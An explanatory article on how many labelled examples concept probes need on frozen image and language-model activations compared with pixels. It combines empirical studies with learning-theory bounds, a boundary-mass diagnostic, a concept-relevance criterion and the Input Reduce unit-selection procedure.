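Going from 200 to 1,000 labels added between two and six points of accuracy. Switching networks changed accuracy by up to 39 points, and 200 labels on the best network gave higher accuracy than 1,000 on any other. The two ResNet-50 rows are the same design with different training. ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family, did worse than both, so the benefit of size in the 2025 study doesn't apply to networks that also differ in their training.

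Individual results are noisy. For one concept on the best network, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.5% and then rose to 97.5% as the number of labels increased. The published values differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests tests of 200 pictures and a standard error of two to three points. Differences of a point or two in the averages are too small to be reliable.

The network in the bottom row was trained only to fill in hidden parts of images, and readers on it stayed close to guessing even with 1,000 labels. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem on another network trained by filling in images. Linear readers did poorly with 5% and 10% of ImageNet's training labels, even though 5% is around 64,000 labels. A reader that learns which parts of the picture to attend to did much better on the same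 labels, with about as many weights as a linear reader.

At the other extreme, extra labels improve readers only slightly on some current networks. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested readers on frozen image networks with between one and 16 labelled pictures per class. Across eleven datasets, average accuracy on the weakest set of activations rose from 74.8% with one picture per class to 87.2% with 16. On the strongest, it rose from 87.1% to 91.6%, a gain of only 4.5 points. These readers predict classes rather than concepts, and they also use text as if it were another labelled example, so they have more than one picture per class to learn from even in the smallest test.

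More labelled examples can make readers more consistent as well as more accurate. Two equally accurate readers trained on different samples may rely on different combinations of activations, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret them. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) measures how much readers vary between runs as the number N of random comparison images grows. For concepts such as "striped" on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, the variance of one kind of non-linear reader followed 2.91/N + 0.0168 at one layer and 1.09/N + 0.0135 at another. The first term falls below the second at about 170 and 80 images respectively, and beyond that, adding more random images reduces the variance little. Random images are easy to collect, though, because nobody has to search them for the concept.

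### Readers on language models

Language models also turn their input into lists of activations, so the same kind of reader works on them. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear readers for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on seven models with up to 9 billion weights. They had 8,296 to 15,350 example texts per concept, far more than the image studies had. On Llama-3-8B, the ambition reader at the last layer was right about 92% of the time.

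They tested smaller readers by compressing the 4,096 activations of each text into far fewer numbers, using texts without concept labels to find the compression. The last-layer reader still reached 88% with 80 numbers and 84% with 40. A reader with 80 weights can usually learn from far fewer examples than one with 4,096, so several thousand texts may have been more than necessary. This is a guess, because they didn't test smaller training sets.

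In a test similar to the linear classifier on pixels, their reader received only the average of the model's word representations, before any layer had combined them, and detected ambition with 87% accuracy. The choice of words apparently revealed much of the concept, so a classifier trained directly on the text might also do well with few labels. For short texts like these, reading deeper layers might reduce the number of labels needed only modestly.

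Abdelwahab and colleagues had another language model write and label the examples, and they hand-checked a few hundred per concept. They required the automatic labels to agree with people more than 90% of the time, which still leaves room for many errors. There is also less reason to limit the number of labels when a model can easily supply thousands.

Other researchers have begun to fit learning curves for such readers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) models a reader's error as falling with more examples until it reaches a floor, with one parameter for how early the fall comes. Readers also tend to do better on larger models, but the size of the improvement varies widely. For one type of reader, the exponents of this trend ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. If error falls as a power of model size, a model ten times larger would reduce the reader's errors by about 9% at the lowest exponent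 and 77% at the highest.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) makes the strongest claim about small numbers, and it compares several types of reader. The simplest computes the average activations ā⁺ of the positive examples and ā⁻ of the negative ones, and scores a new text with activations a by

cos(a, ā⁺) − cos(a, ā⁻),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. With only two averages to estimate, such a reader has little opportunity to overfit. A handful of positive examples is not necessarily a handful of labels, since the negatives count too. For rare behaviour, however, the positives are the expensive part, because almost any ordinary text will do as a negative.

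## Why can activations need fewer labels than pixels?

It can't be because activations contain extra information about the picture. A frozen network computes them from the pixels alone, so anything they reveal about a passenger car was already in the pixels. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

I(C; f(X)) ≤ I(C; X),

where C is the concept label, X the picture and f(X) its activations. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

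The best possible classifier on pixels is also at least as accurate as the best possible reader, because any reader g on the activations gives a classifier on the pixels, g(f(x)). The pixel classifier may well be more accurate, because networks tend to discard information that their task doesn't need.

Activations can make information easier for a learner to use. Suppose a circle can appear in any of 100 places with equal probability, and the concept is "contains a circle". A learner that treats each place separately and has seen 100 positive examples will meet a new circle in an unfamiliar place about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. It needs about 300 positive examples to bring this down to 5%. If one activation is high whenever there is a circle anywhere, a learner that knows which activation to look at needs only a couple of labels to set a threshold. A convolutional network trained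 from pixels falls in between. It applies the same filters everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn each place separately, but it still has to find filters that respond to circles in wagons and not to wheels.

Activations help because of the frozen network's weights, which were learned using 25,000 other labels. The data-processing inequality takes f as given and doesn't count what went into choosing it. Someone who had f could apply it to the pixels and be no worse off than someone who had the activations. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, show that an unrestricted learner that knows a reversible transformation can do equally well before and after it. Activations can therefore save labels only for learners that are restricted in some way or don't know f, which includes all practical learners.

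### Counting weights does not explain the saving

Having fewer weights to fit does not explain why readers need fewer labels on the train pictures. With 10,481 adjustable values and 800 training pictures, even the linear reader can normally fit any labelling, including a random one. Guarantees based on the number of weights cannot explain why the readers still averaged 96.6% on new pictures, because those guarantees are useful only when there are many more labels than weights.

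For the same reason, it isn't enough to point out that a convolutional network has hundreds of thousands of weights.

It is more useful to ask how many different rules the learner might end up with. Suppose it chooses among N rules, one of which is always right, and takes any rule that agrees with all n training labels. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of pictures survives n random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most N such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below N·e^(−εn). This is at most δ when

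n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. At an error of 5%, doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 labels (ln 2/0.05).

A linear reader can place its boundary in infinitely many ways, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. The search can still be small if the activations leave a wide gap between pictures with and without the concept, or if the concept depends on only a few activations.

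### A wide gap makes the number of activations irrelevant

Suppose a linear boundary separates the pictures with the concept from those without it, and every picture is at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the boundary. Let R be the greatest length of any picture's list of activations, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared activations. To simplify the algebra, we treat the threshold as the weight of one extra activation that is always 1.

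The perceptron, one of the oldest training methods, starts with all weights at zero and takes the pictures one at a time. It changes the weights w only after a mistake, adding the picture's activations if the concept is present and subtracting them if it is absent. Let u be the direction perpendicular to the good boundary, with length 1. Each mistake increases w·u by at least γ. It also increases the squared length of w by at most R², because w was pointing the wrong way for that picture. After M mistakes,

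Mγ ≤ w·u ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√M, and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)².

This argument does not depend on the number of activations. If we run through n random pictures once and pick one of the n successive versions of the reader at random, the expected error of that version is at most (R/γ)²/n. With R/γ = 5, the perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes, and 500 labels guarantee an expected error of 5% or less. With R/γ = 20, the same guarantee requires 8,000 labels. A network that separated the two groups enough to reduce R/γ from 20 to 5 would therefore cut the number of labels needed for this guarantee by a factor of 16.

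Unlike a count of weights, this bound depends on whether the labels follow a real concept or are random. If the activations of 800 pictures are all perpendicular to one another and have length R, a linear reader can fit any labels for them, but the margin γ may be as small as R/√800. At that margin, (R/γ)² = 800, so the bound only guarantees an error of at most 100%.

The bound also helps explain why regularised readers did better in the 2025 comparison. If a linear reader's score must be at least 1 for every picture with the concept and at most −1 for every other picture, the distance from the boundary to the nearest picture is at least 1/‖w‖. Penalising large weights therefore favours wide margins. Real concepts rarely separate perfectly, but some versions of the bound allow pictures on the wrong side, with a weaker guarantee.

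But nobody knows the margin in advance. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) avoids margin bounds for this reason, even though it proves that an accurate linear reader exists. Training a network to recognise type A trains tends to move their activations away from those of other trains, but it doesn't necessarily separate trains with a freight wagon well from those without one.

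### A concept may depend on only a few activations

Suppose the concept depends on only k of the d activations, but we don't know which. There are fewer than dᵏ ways to choose them, so the choice adds at most k ln d to the logarithm of the number of rules. One accurate reader for war trains uses four units. With k = 4 and d = 10,480, the bound is 4 × 9.26 ≈ 37.

It would be wrong to read this as "37 labels are enough". For a complete guarantee, suppose each activation is simply on or off. There are about 500 trillion ways to choose four activations out of 10,480, and 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules for each choice. The logarithm of the total is about 45. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the formula above gives

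n ≥ (45 + 3) / 0.05 ≈ 960.

Most of these labels are needed because of the accuracy, not the length of the list. With 1,000 activations instead of 10,480, it would still take about 770 labels.

A train picture consists of 69,312 pixel values. If four of them, each either high or low, determined whether the train has a passenger car, the same calculation shows that about 1,110 labels would be enough to find the rule, only 16% more than for activations. But no four pixel values determine this, because the train's position varies and wheels are round too. Activations help if the network has already processed the picture enough for a short rule to exist.

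A learner also has to look for short rules. Trying all 500 trillion choices is impractical, so researchers use penalties or selection procedures that favour small sets. The absolute-value penalty described earlier does this, but the ridge penalty doesn't, because it penalises a few large weights as much as many small ones with the same sum of squares. The mapping network's lead in the 2025 comparison fits the sparse explanation, but the study did not isolate the effect of sparsity.

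All these figures are upper bounds on the number of labels needed. They have to hold for every arrangement of pictures that meets the assumptions, and a learner often needs far fewer labels in practice. Dividing the upper bound for pixels by the one for activations therefore doesn't tell us how many times more labels pixels need. Even if we can guarantee success on pixels only with 8,000 labels, 300 may be enough. To prove that activations need fewer labels, we also need a lower bound on the number required to learn from pixels.

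### Pretraining can pay for the difficult part

The bounds so far assume that the activations are already good. Theorists who study shared representations try to show that training on other data makes the activations good.

HaoChen and colleagues studied networks trained without labels. Their method makes two altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network f to give the copies similar outputs. The training loss is

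−2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x and x⁺ are altered copies of the same picture, x⁻ is an altered copy of a randomly chosen picture, and E is an average. The first term rewards similar outputs for the two copies. The second pushes the outputs for unrelated pictures towards being perpendicular.

We can treat every possible altered picture as a point, and link two points if they could come from the same original. Two very different French bulldogs may then be connected by a long chain of similar bulldogs, while links between dogs and cats are very rare. In effect, the training finds the groups of linked points. The proof assumes that there are at most m groups, that one can tell the label of an altered picture with an error of at most α, and that the neural network is flexible enough to minimise the loss.

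To see why a weighted sum is enough, let the network have q outputs, and assign each altered picture the number 1 if the best possible classifier says "present" and 0 otherwise. Two copies of the same picture rarely get different labels, so this assignment changes across very few links. Any pattern that the q outputs fail to capture must change across many links, and the number λ measures how much. The outputs therefore miss only a small part of the labels, and some weighted sum of the outputs gives a score that matches the labels with a mean squared error of at most α/λ. If α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.01. With a threshold of one half, an answer is wrong only if the score is off by at least a half, which in this example can happen for at most 4% of altered pictures.

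The full theorem also covers training with limited data. For a concept with r classes and n labels, the part of the error bound that depends on the labels is

r·B·√(q/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

up to a constant, where B limits the size of the reader's weights. The complexity of the class of networks used in pretraining, which can be enormous, affects how many unlabelled pictures the method needs. It doesn't affect how many labels the reader needs. This is the formal version of the idea that pretraining pays for the difficult part.

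The theorem is valuable for what its formula leaves out, but it is no use for predicting how many labels are needed. It requires B to be at least about 2(q + 1), so for a yes-or-no concept and ten outputs the first term is 44·√(10/n). Getting that term below 0.1 takes about 1.9 million labels, before including the constant.

The theorem also covers only labels that combine whole groups, such as "dog" for all dog breeds, and not labels that split a group. If the alterations change colours strongly, nobody can reliably tell from an altered picture whether a bird had a yellow belly, so α is large and the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

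### Earlier tasks have to cover the new concept

The train networks learned from labels, as did most of the networks in the 2025 comparison. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) analyses this situation. In its simplest model, an input consists of d numbers, and all tasks depend on the same q weighted sums of them, called features, with q much smaller than d. Each task combines the features with its own weights. A learner first finds the features from T source tasks with n₁ labels each, then freezes them and fits q weights to n labels for the new task.

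Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error is at most

σ²·(qd/(n₁T) + q/n),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term covers mistakes in the features and the second covers mistakes in the reader. Learning the new task directly from the d inputs gives σ²·d/n. For ordinary linear regression this is also roughly the error that occurs in practice, so the comparison is more than one upper bound against another.

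Suppose d = 1,000, q = 10 and there are 50 source tasks with 10,000 labels each. With 500 labels for the new task, the bound is σ²·(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.04σ². Direct learning needs 25,000 labels to reach the same bound, 50 times as many. With unlimited source data, the ratio would be d/q = 100. With the source data in this example, the term for the features stays at 0.02σ² no matter how many labels the new task has.

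Du and colleagues extended the result to features that are not weighted sums, which brings it closer to neural networks. The extended result requires all the tasks to use the same kind of pictures.

These results depend on the source tasks being diverse. Imagine that trains have two hidden features, circles and doubled walls, and that every source task depends only on circles. Training then has no reason to find the feature for walls, and a reader for walls gains nothing however many source labels there are. To rule this out, Du and colleagues collect the weights of the source tasks in a matrix W with one column per task, and require

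σ_q(W)² ≥ constant × T/q,

where σ_q(W) is the matrix's q-th largest singular value. Roughly, this means that even the least used direction among the q features gets its fair share of the tasks. Without such a condition, earlier theory had given a bound on the order of 1/√T + 1/√n, in which extra labels for existing source tasks don't help at all. With 50 source tasks, the first term stays at 0.14 even if each task has a billion labels.

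The train networks don't meet this requirement, because each learned a single yes-or-no task and the theorem for weighted sums needs at least 2q tasks. Du and colleagues note that one task with many classes can replace many tasks if the classes are diverse enough, so a network that recognises 200 bird species or 1,000 kinds of object comes closer to meeting the requirement. Yet readers on network A recognised reinforced wagons with 99.5% accuracy, probably because a network can't recognise type A trains reliably without detecting doubled walls at some intermediate step. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it has one set of features and no intermediate steps.

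Nozawa and Sato (2022) give an informal version of the diversity requirement in *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning*. They expect a network trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object to be useful for handwritten digits, but probably not the other way round, because handwritten digits don't contain complicated patterns.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, allow readers that are not linear. Let ℱ be the set of possible readers, ℋ the set of possible networks beneath them, and C(·) a measure of how complex a set is. With t source tasks, n₁ labels per source task and n labels for the new one, the excess error is on the order of

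(1/ν)·√((C(ℋ) + t·C(ℱ))/(n₁t)) + √(C(ℱ)/n).

If source data are plentiful, the new task needs a number of labels proportional to C(ℱ). Learning it in isolation requires a number proportional to the combined complexity of readers and networks, which can be far larger. ν measures how well the source tasks cover the features. If ν falls from 1 to 0.1, the first term becomes ten times as large, and offsetting the increase takes about 100 times as much source data. More labels for the new concept can't reduce this term, since it doesn't depend on n.

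The theorem also assumes that some reader in ℱ, applied to the true shared features, gives the best possible prediction of the new concept. It therefore shows how many labels are saved if the concept is readable, but doesn't establish whether "has an open-roofed wagon" is readable from a particular network. In some theoretical settings, keeping the network frozen is a mistake.

### The features need not be few

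The theorems that assume a small number of features, q, seem a poor match for 10,480 activations. Du and colleagues therefore also analysed representations of any size, where they limited the reader's flexibility by constraining its weights instead of the number of features.

They explain the idea with a simple case. Suppose pretraining multiplies each input xⱼ by a number bⱼ that reflects how useful the input was for the source tasks. If the reader is trained with a ridge penalty, its weight wⱼ on bⱼxⱼ adds wⱼ² to the penalty. The effective weight on the original input is vⱼ = bⱼwⱼ, so the added penalty equals (vⱼ/bⱼ)². If b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.1, the same effective weight adds 100 times as much penalty on the second input as on the first. The reader can still use the second input, but only if the labels provide strong evidence for it.

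Pretraining changes which solutions are easy to learn, without removing any inputs or reducing the number of weights. In the general result, the reduction in labels depends on the effective number of directions in which the data vary and on the "intrinsic rank" of the source tasks, which is roughly how many directions they use. If the data vary equally in 1,000 directions and the tasks use 10 of them equally, the bound on the number of labels is 100 times lower with pretraining than without it, provided source data are plentiful.

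This seems to be the best theoretical description of a linear reader on a large layer. It also suggests that stretching or shrinking the activations can change how many labels a reader needs, even though doing so adds no information.

### Fewer pictures near the boundary

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of such stretching with a quantity they call effective boundary complexity, or boundary mass for short. A reader trained on few labels usually puts its boundary in slightly the wrong place and misclassifies the pictures between that boundary and the right one. If few pictures lie there, the misplacement causes few errors.

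Let A be the region of activations where a classifier f answers "yes", ∂A its boundary, and p the density of pictures. The definition is

ψ(f, P) = 2·∫_∂A p / min{P(A), 1 − P(A)}.

The numerator adds up the density along the boundary. For a small distance t, the share of pictures within t of the boundary is about t times the numerator. The denominator is the share of pictures in the smaller of the two predicted classes.

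If the activations follow a standard normal distribution in every direction and the boundary has half the pictures on each side, the density at the boundary is 0.399, so ψ = 2 × 0.399/0.5 ≈ 1.60. About 8% of pictures then lie within 0.1 of the boundary. Doubling every activation's distance from the boundary reduces that share to about 4% and ψ to 0.80.

Stretching along the boundary has no such effect. If it makes the boundary three times as long, it also spreads the pictures three times as thinly, and the two changes cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any smooth, invertible transformation, including ones that bend the boundary, only stretching or compression perpendicular to the boundary matters, to a first approximation. A stretch diagonal to the boundary has an intermediate effect. For example, doubling one of two activations that matter equally multiplies ψ by √((1 + ¼)/2) ≈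 0.79, compared with 0.5 for a perpendicular stretch.

The denominator matters for rare concepts. If the boundary lies two standard deviations from the mean, only 2.3% of pictures show the concept. Few pictures lie near the boundary, but that is still a lot compared with the number that show the concept, so ψ is about 4.7.

The margin bound gives a similar result. Suppose every list of activations has length 10 and the pictures lie between 1 and 3 away from the boundary. The limit on the number of mistakes, (R/γ)², is then 100. Doubling the distances from the boundary raises the smallest to 2 and the largest squared length to 100 − 9 + 36 = 127, so the limit falls to about 32.

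Doubling all the activations leaves R/γ unchanged but halves ψ, although the pictures are arranged exactly as before. Comparing boundary mass across networks is therefore only meaningful if their activations are on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues standardise the activations, and the resulting ranking of readers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the ranking for raw activations.

### Does boundary mass predict the number of labels?

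Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula on 74 transformations of artificial two-dimensional data. The median difference between the predicted and measured boundary mass was 0.38%. This result confirms the geometry, but the check didn't use real activations.

They then collected the activations of two frozen image networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For eight pairs of classes per network, they fitted a linear reader to the full data and stretched the activations along the direction perpendicular to its boundary. They trained new readers on small samples and recorded how many labels per class the readers needed to reach 90% of the best accuracy with full data.

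| Stretch across the boundary | Labels needed per class | Accuracy with 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.47 | 88.3% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 3.62 | 94.5% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 98.1% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 98.9% |

Doubling the distances reduced the number of labels needed per class from 3.62 to 2.08. An equal stretch along the boundary changed that number by 0.02. Doubling the distances again lowered it only to 2.00, probably because two labels per class was the smallest number tested.

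This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the photographs and labels stayed the same and only the geometry changed. But it doesn't save labels, because the researchers found the direction of the stretch with a reader trained on all of them. The stretched activations therefore contain a strong hint about the answer. To save labels this way, a frozen network would have to stretch the right direction without having seen labels for the concept.

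Boundary mass can also fall without improving accuracy. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for pictures near the boundary when training linear classifiers on frozen activations. The measured boundary mass fell by 16% to 36%, but accuracy with the same number of labels dropped by up to 0.17 percentage points. When they used a related penalty while training a whole network, the accuracy of readers with 20 labels per class rose from 44.5% to 48.3%. However, training the whole network also changes much else, so this gain may not come from boundary mass.

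The evidence is weaker for differences between real networks. Zhang and colleagues compared four frozen networks on 40 pairs of CIFAR-100 classes. Relative to the average for each pair, boundary mass correlated at 0.49 with the number of labels needed, about as strongly as ordinary accuracy on held-out pictures did (−0.53). Adding boundary mass to a large set of other measures raised the share of variation explained from 73.4% to 74.9%. On a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, the share rose from 70.1% to 70.9%, which could easily be chance. When two networks were within one percentage point of each other with full data, the one with less boundary mass needed fewer labels in 54.3% of cases, counting ties as half.

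A further test gave a much higher correlation, 0.78, between boundary mass and the number of randomly chosen labels a reader needed. It used readers trained on only two labels per class, so one could predict early in a labelling project how many labels a reader will need. But the correlation combines easy and difficult pairs of classes, and part of it may arise because classes that are hard to tell apart have more pictures near the boundary and need more labels on any network.

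The main experiments compare frozen networks or altered activations with one another, so they don't show how much of the gap between activations and pixels comes from boundary mass. The same method would be difficult to use on the train pictures, because the practical estimate counts pictures near a linear boundary. The linear classifier on pixels got only 52% right, so pixel space has no useful linear boundary to measure from.

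## Which concepts and layers give the advantage?

A network trained to recognise type A trains learns to separate pictures for that one purpose. Other concepts benefit only if they are connected with type A trains, and only in layers where the connection shows. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried to predict which concepts would benefit using only the concepts' definitions, before anyone labels a picture.

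### What makes a concept relevant

Roughly, a concept is relevant to a class if there is some situation in which learning that the concept applies lets us infer the class. The formal version uses the ontology, written T, and a set A of simple facts, such as "wagon w is a passenger car", or their negations. Concept C₁ is relevant to class C₂ if we can choose A so that, for a train x,

T, A ⊭ C₂(x),

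T, A ∪ {C₁(x)} ⊨ C₂(x),

T, A ∪ {C₁(x)} ⊭ ⊥,

where ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "doesn't imply", and ⊥ is a contradiction. In words, the facts in A don't prove that x belongs to the class, adding C₁ proves it, and the addition contradicts nothing. Without the third line every concept could count as relevant, because contradictory statements imply everything.

Type A consists of war trains and empty trains, and any train with a reinforced wagon and a passenger car is a war train. Suppose we know only that a train has a passenger car. This doesn't prove that the train is type A. If we also learn that it has a reinforced wagon, it must be a war train and therefore type A. So "has a reinforced wagon" is relevant to network A. "Has an open-roofed wagon" isn't relevant to any of the three networks, because it never completes a proof of the train's type.

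Relevance is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how often a concept matters. "War train" and "has a reinforced wagon" both count as relevant, although the first alone proves that a train is type A, while the second does so only if the train also has a passenger car.

The definition also covers only what a concept's presence can prove. In the part of the ontology that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite print, a freight wagon never helps to prove that a train is type A, but it does rule out an empty train. They still count "has a freight wagon" as relevant to network A, perhaps because of definitions in the full ontology. Ruling out a class is as useful to a network as proving it, so a definition that covers both would probably better predict which concepts readers can find.

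### The same eleven concepts on three networks

The preliminary experiment of 2021 tested the prediction on eleven concepts and all three train networks, with 800 training pictures per reader. Readers were mostly most accurate for relevant concepts and least accurate for non-relevant ones. They recognised reinforced wagons best from network A and rural trains best from network C, the networks for which those concepts are relevant.

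Comparing one concept across networks is more convincing than comparing different concepts on one network. A reinforced wagon is equally hard to see whichever network processes the picture, so the difference in reader performance must come from what the networks learned or from their designs. The result for "has an open-roofed wagon" is weaker evidence. Readers failed on this concept in every network, as predicted, but they might have failed because an open roof is hard to see. Separating the two explanations would require a fourth network trained on a type of train defined by its roofs.

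There were exceptions in both directions. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to network B, yet readers had more trouble with it than its relevance would suggest. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explain that it is redundant once the network has learned "long train" and "passenger train". A long wagon matters for type B if it carries circles or if there is a second long wagon, and those two concepts already cover both cases. If a train has one long wagon and one short one, both empty, the long wagon has no bearing on whether the train is type B, so the network can discard the fact that it is there without making more mistakes.

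The opposite exception is "long train" on network C. It isn't relevant to type C, but readers could extract it, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute to bias in the dataset, where most type C trains are long. Part of this bias may follow from the definitions. A mixed train, one of the two kinds of type C train, needs a freight wagon, a wagon with circles and an empty wagon. If no wagon carries both circles and other shapes, these must be three different wagons, which makes the train long. A network could therefore use a train's length to help rule out mixed trains.

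The 2025 study of eight networks found that readers for non-relevant concepts need more labels and still end up less accurate. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the weaker incentive for a network to retain information that its task doesn't require. However, the curves for non-relevant concepts can come only from the trains and traffic signs, the only cases where the researchers applied the formal definition of relevance. They counted all the bird concepts as relevant because the labels were based on an expert's guide to identifying birds, and they judged the concepts for clothing, scenes and ImageNet to be relevant in the informal sense.

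They also caution that a concept's relevance to the task doesn't guarantee that the network represents it, because a network may solve the task without following human definitions. For example, a bird network could identify a species from its bill and wings without using the yellow belly that a field guide mentions.

For non-relevant concepts, the label ratio could easily fall below 1. If a reader levels off at 70%, more labels won't get it to 90%, while a convolutional network trained from pixels might reach that with a few thousand. This is a guess, because neither study trained convolutional networks on non-relevant concepts.

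A concept can also be easy to read from a network without saving many labelled examples. In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) trained linear readers for about 200 concepts on ResNet50, a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Colour readers were generally the most accurate, whichever layer they used. But colour is also easy to learn from pixels, so these readers may save few examples, as with the traffic signs. Readers should save the most examples for concepts that are hard to learn from pixels and that the network's task depends on.

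### Early layers may be too early and late layers too late

Reading too late in a network can lose the information a concept reader needs. If network A classified perfectly, its last unit would give the same output for a war train and an empty train, since both are type A. No reader could distinguish the two trains from that output alone, although the network must have processed them differently a few layers earlier. Reading too early leaves more for the reader to learn, such as which edges form a circle inside a wagon.

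The best layer depends on the concept. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained linear readers at different depths of a smaller network, ResNet-18. Readers for "snake" became steadily more accurate with depth. Readers for "high-low frequency" (a finely patterned area next to a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background) did best in the middle layers and got worse towards the final ones. Konz and colleagues suggest that the network merges this pattern into higher-level concepts related to its classes.

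The snake result is unsurprising, since 17 of the network's 1,000 classes are snakes. The frequency-pattern result needs some caution because its positive examples were the pictures that most strongly activated certain middle-layer units in another convolutional network. That choice may favour middle layers. The validation set also had only 20 pictures, so each one counts for five percentage points, although the published figures are averages over five networks.

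Chyung and colleagues got their best average accuracy over roughly 200 concepts, 84.4%, from the third of ResNet50's four blocks of layers. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used only the fourth block in their ResNets, because the earlier blocks did not yet seem to capture the concepts they wanted. The two studies used different concepts and differently trained networks. Chyung and colleagues also averaged activations over positions in the picture where necessary, so that a concept reader did not have to learn a concept separately at each position. This may have helped with the earlier blocks.

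The pattern is similar in language models. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports particularly strong results from middle layers, while the last layer can become too specialised for the task the model was trained on.

Researchers can try every layer and keep the one that does best on the validation pictures, but with few labels this is as unreliable as choosing among 22 convolutional designs. *Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) proposes a method that automatically picks the layer by how informative and how regular its activations are with respect to the concept, and tests it on several networks and datasets. Information alone would be a poor guide. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study of a chess-playing network, gives the example of an encrypted picture, which holds exactly as much information as the original. The method therefore also needs the regularity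 criterion, which favours layers where a small classifier can find the concept easily.

Concept readers can need different numbers of labels even when they use the same layer of two networks with the same design. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. In each pair, one network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then had the same final training on all ten digits and classified about 98.5% of test pictures correctly. Mutlu froze the networks and trained linear readers to recognise the digits from the last hidden layer.

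| Labels per digit | Average lead of networks that learned 0 to 4 first |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.01 points |
| 50 | 0.58 points |
| 100 | 0.29 points |
| 500 | 0.09 points |

The differences are all small, and only the one at 50 labels was statistically significant. Still, the pattern fits the idea that two sets of activations can contain nearly the same information but require different numbers of labels to extract it. Someone who compared the networks only with 500 labels per digit would conclude that they were equivalent.

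### Searching for the units that matter

A reader doesn't have to use a whole layer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed a procedure called Input Reduce, which looks for a small set of units that gives the most accurate reader. It works backwards from the output:

1. Take all the units in the layer nearest the output.
2. Train a reader on their activations and measure its accuracy on the validation pictures.
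3. If this is the best accuracy so far, or equals the best with fewer units, record the set as the new best.
4. Rank the units by importance, remove the least important 20%, and return to step 2. A "patience" setting, 8 in this experiment, limits how many attempts in a row may fail before the search leaves the layer.
5. Move one layer towards the input and start again with that layer's units plus the best set so far. Stop when a whole layer produces no new best set.

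Step 4 ranks each input by how much worse the reader gets when that input's values alone are disturbed. In the 2025 study, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead ranked units by their largest absolute weight in the reader, which takes less computation, and used a patience of 3.

The 2021 results for the twelve readers from the direct comparison were as follows.

| Network | Concept | Accuracy with all inputs | Accuracy after selection | Inputs kept |
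|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| A | War train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| A | Empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| A | Has a reinforced wagon | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |
| B | Has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 |
| B | Passenger train | 94.9% | 94.3% | 1,107 |
| B | Long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| B | Freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| C | Has a freight wagon | 94.6% | 95.0% | 519 |
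| C | Rural train | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |
| C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |
| C | Has a long wagon | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12 |

On average, the readers kept 5% of their roughly 10,500 inputs and gained about 0.3 points of accuracy. Few readers kept close to 5%. Six kept 14 inputs or fewer, and the other six kept at least 453. All four readers on network B were in the second group, possibly because its concepts are spread over more units or because the search stopped too soon.

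The search can miss good sets because it stops at the first layer that brings no improvement, even if an earlier layer would have been better. It also compares dozens of candidate sets on the same 200 validation pictures, where an accuracy near 97% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a set can score highest by chance. This may be why some readers did slightly worse on the test pictures after selection.

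When two sets of units score equally well on the validation pictures, Input Reduce keeps the smaller set, which becomes a problem with few labels. A budget of 100 labels leaves 20 validation pictures, and a reader that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. The search may then go on removing units that the reader needs, as long as each smaller set also gets all 20 right. The published gains all used 1,000 labels per concept, and it is unclear whether Input Reduce would help with 100.

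Such drastic selection may work less well on photographs. When Konz and colleagues limited the number of ResNet-18 activations that readers could use, the readers were much less accurate than those that used them all. They removed the other activations in one step, halfway through training, so removing them more gradually might have worked better.

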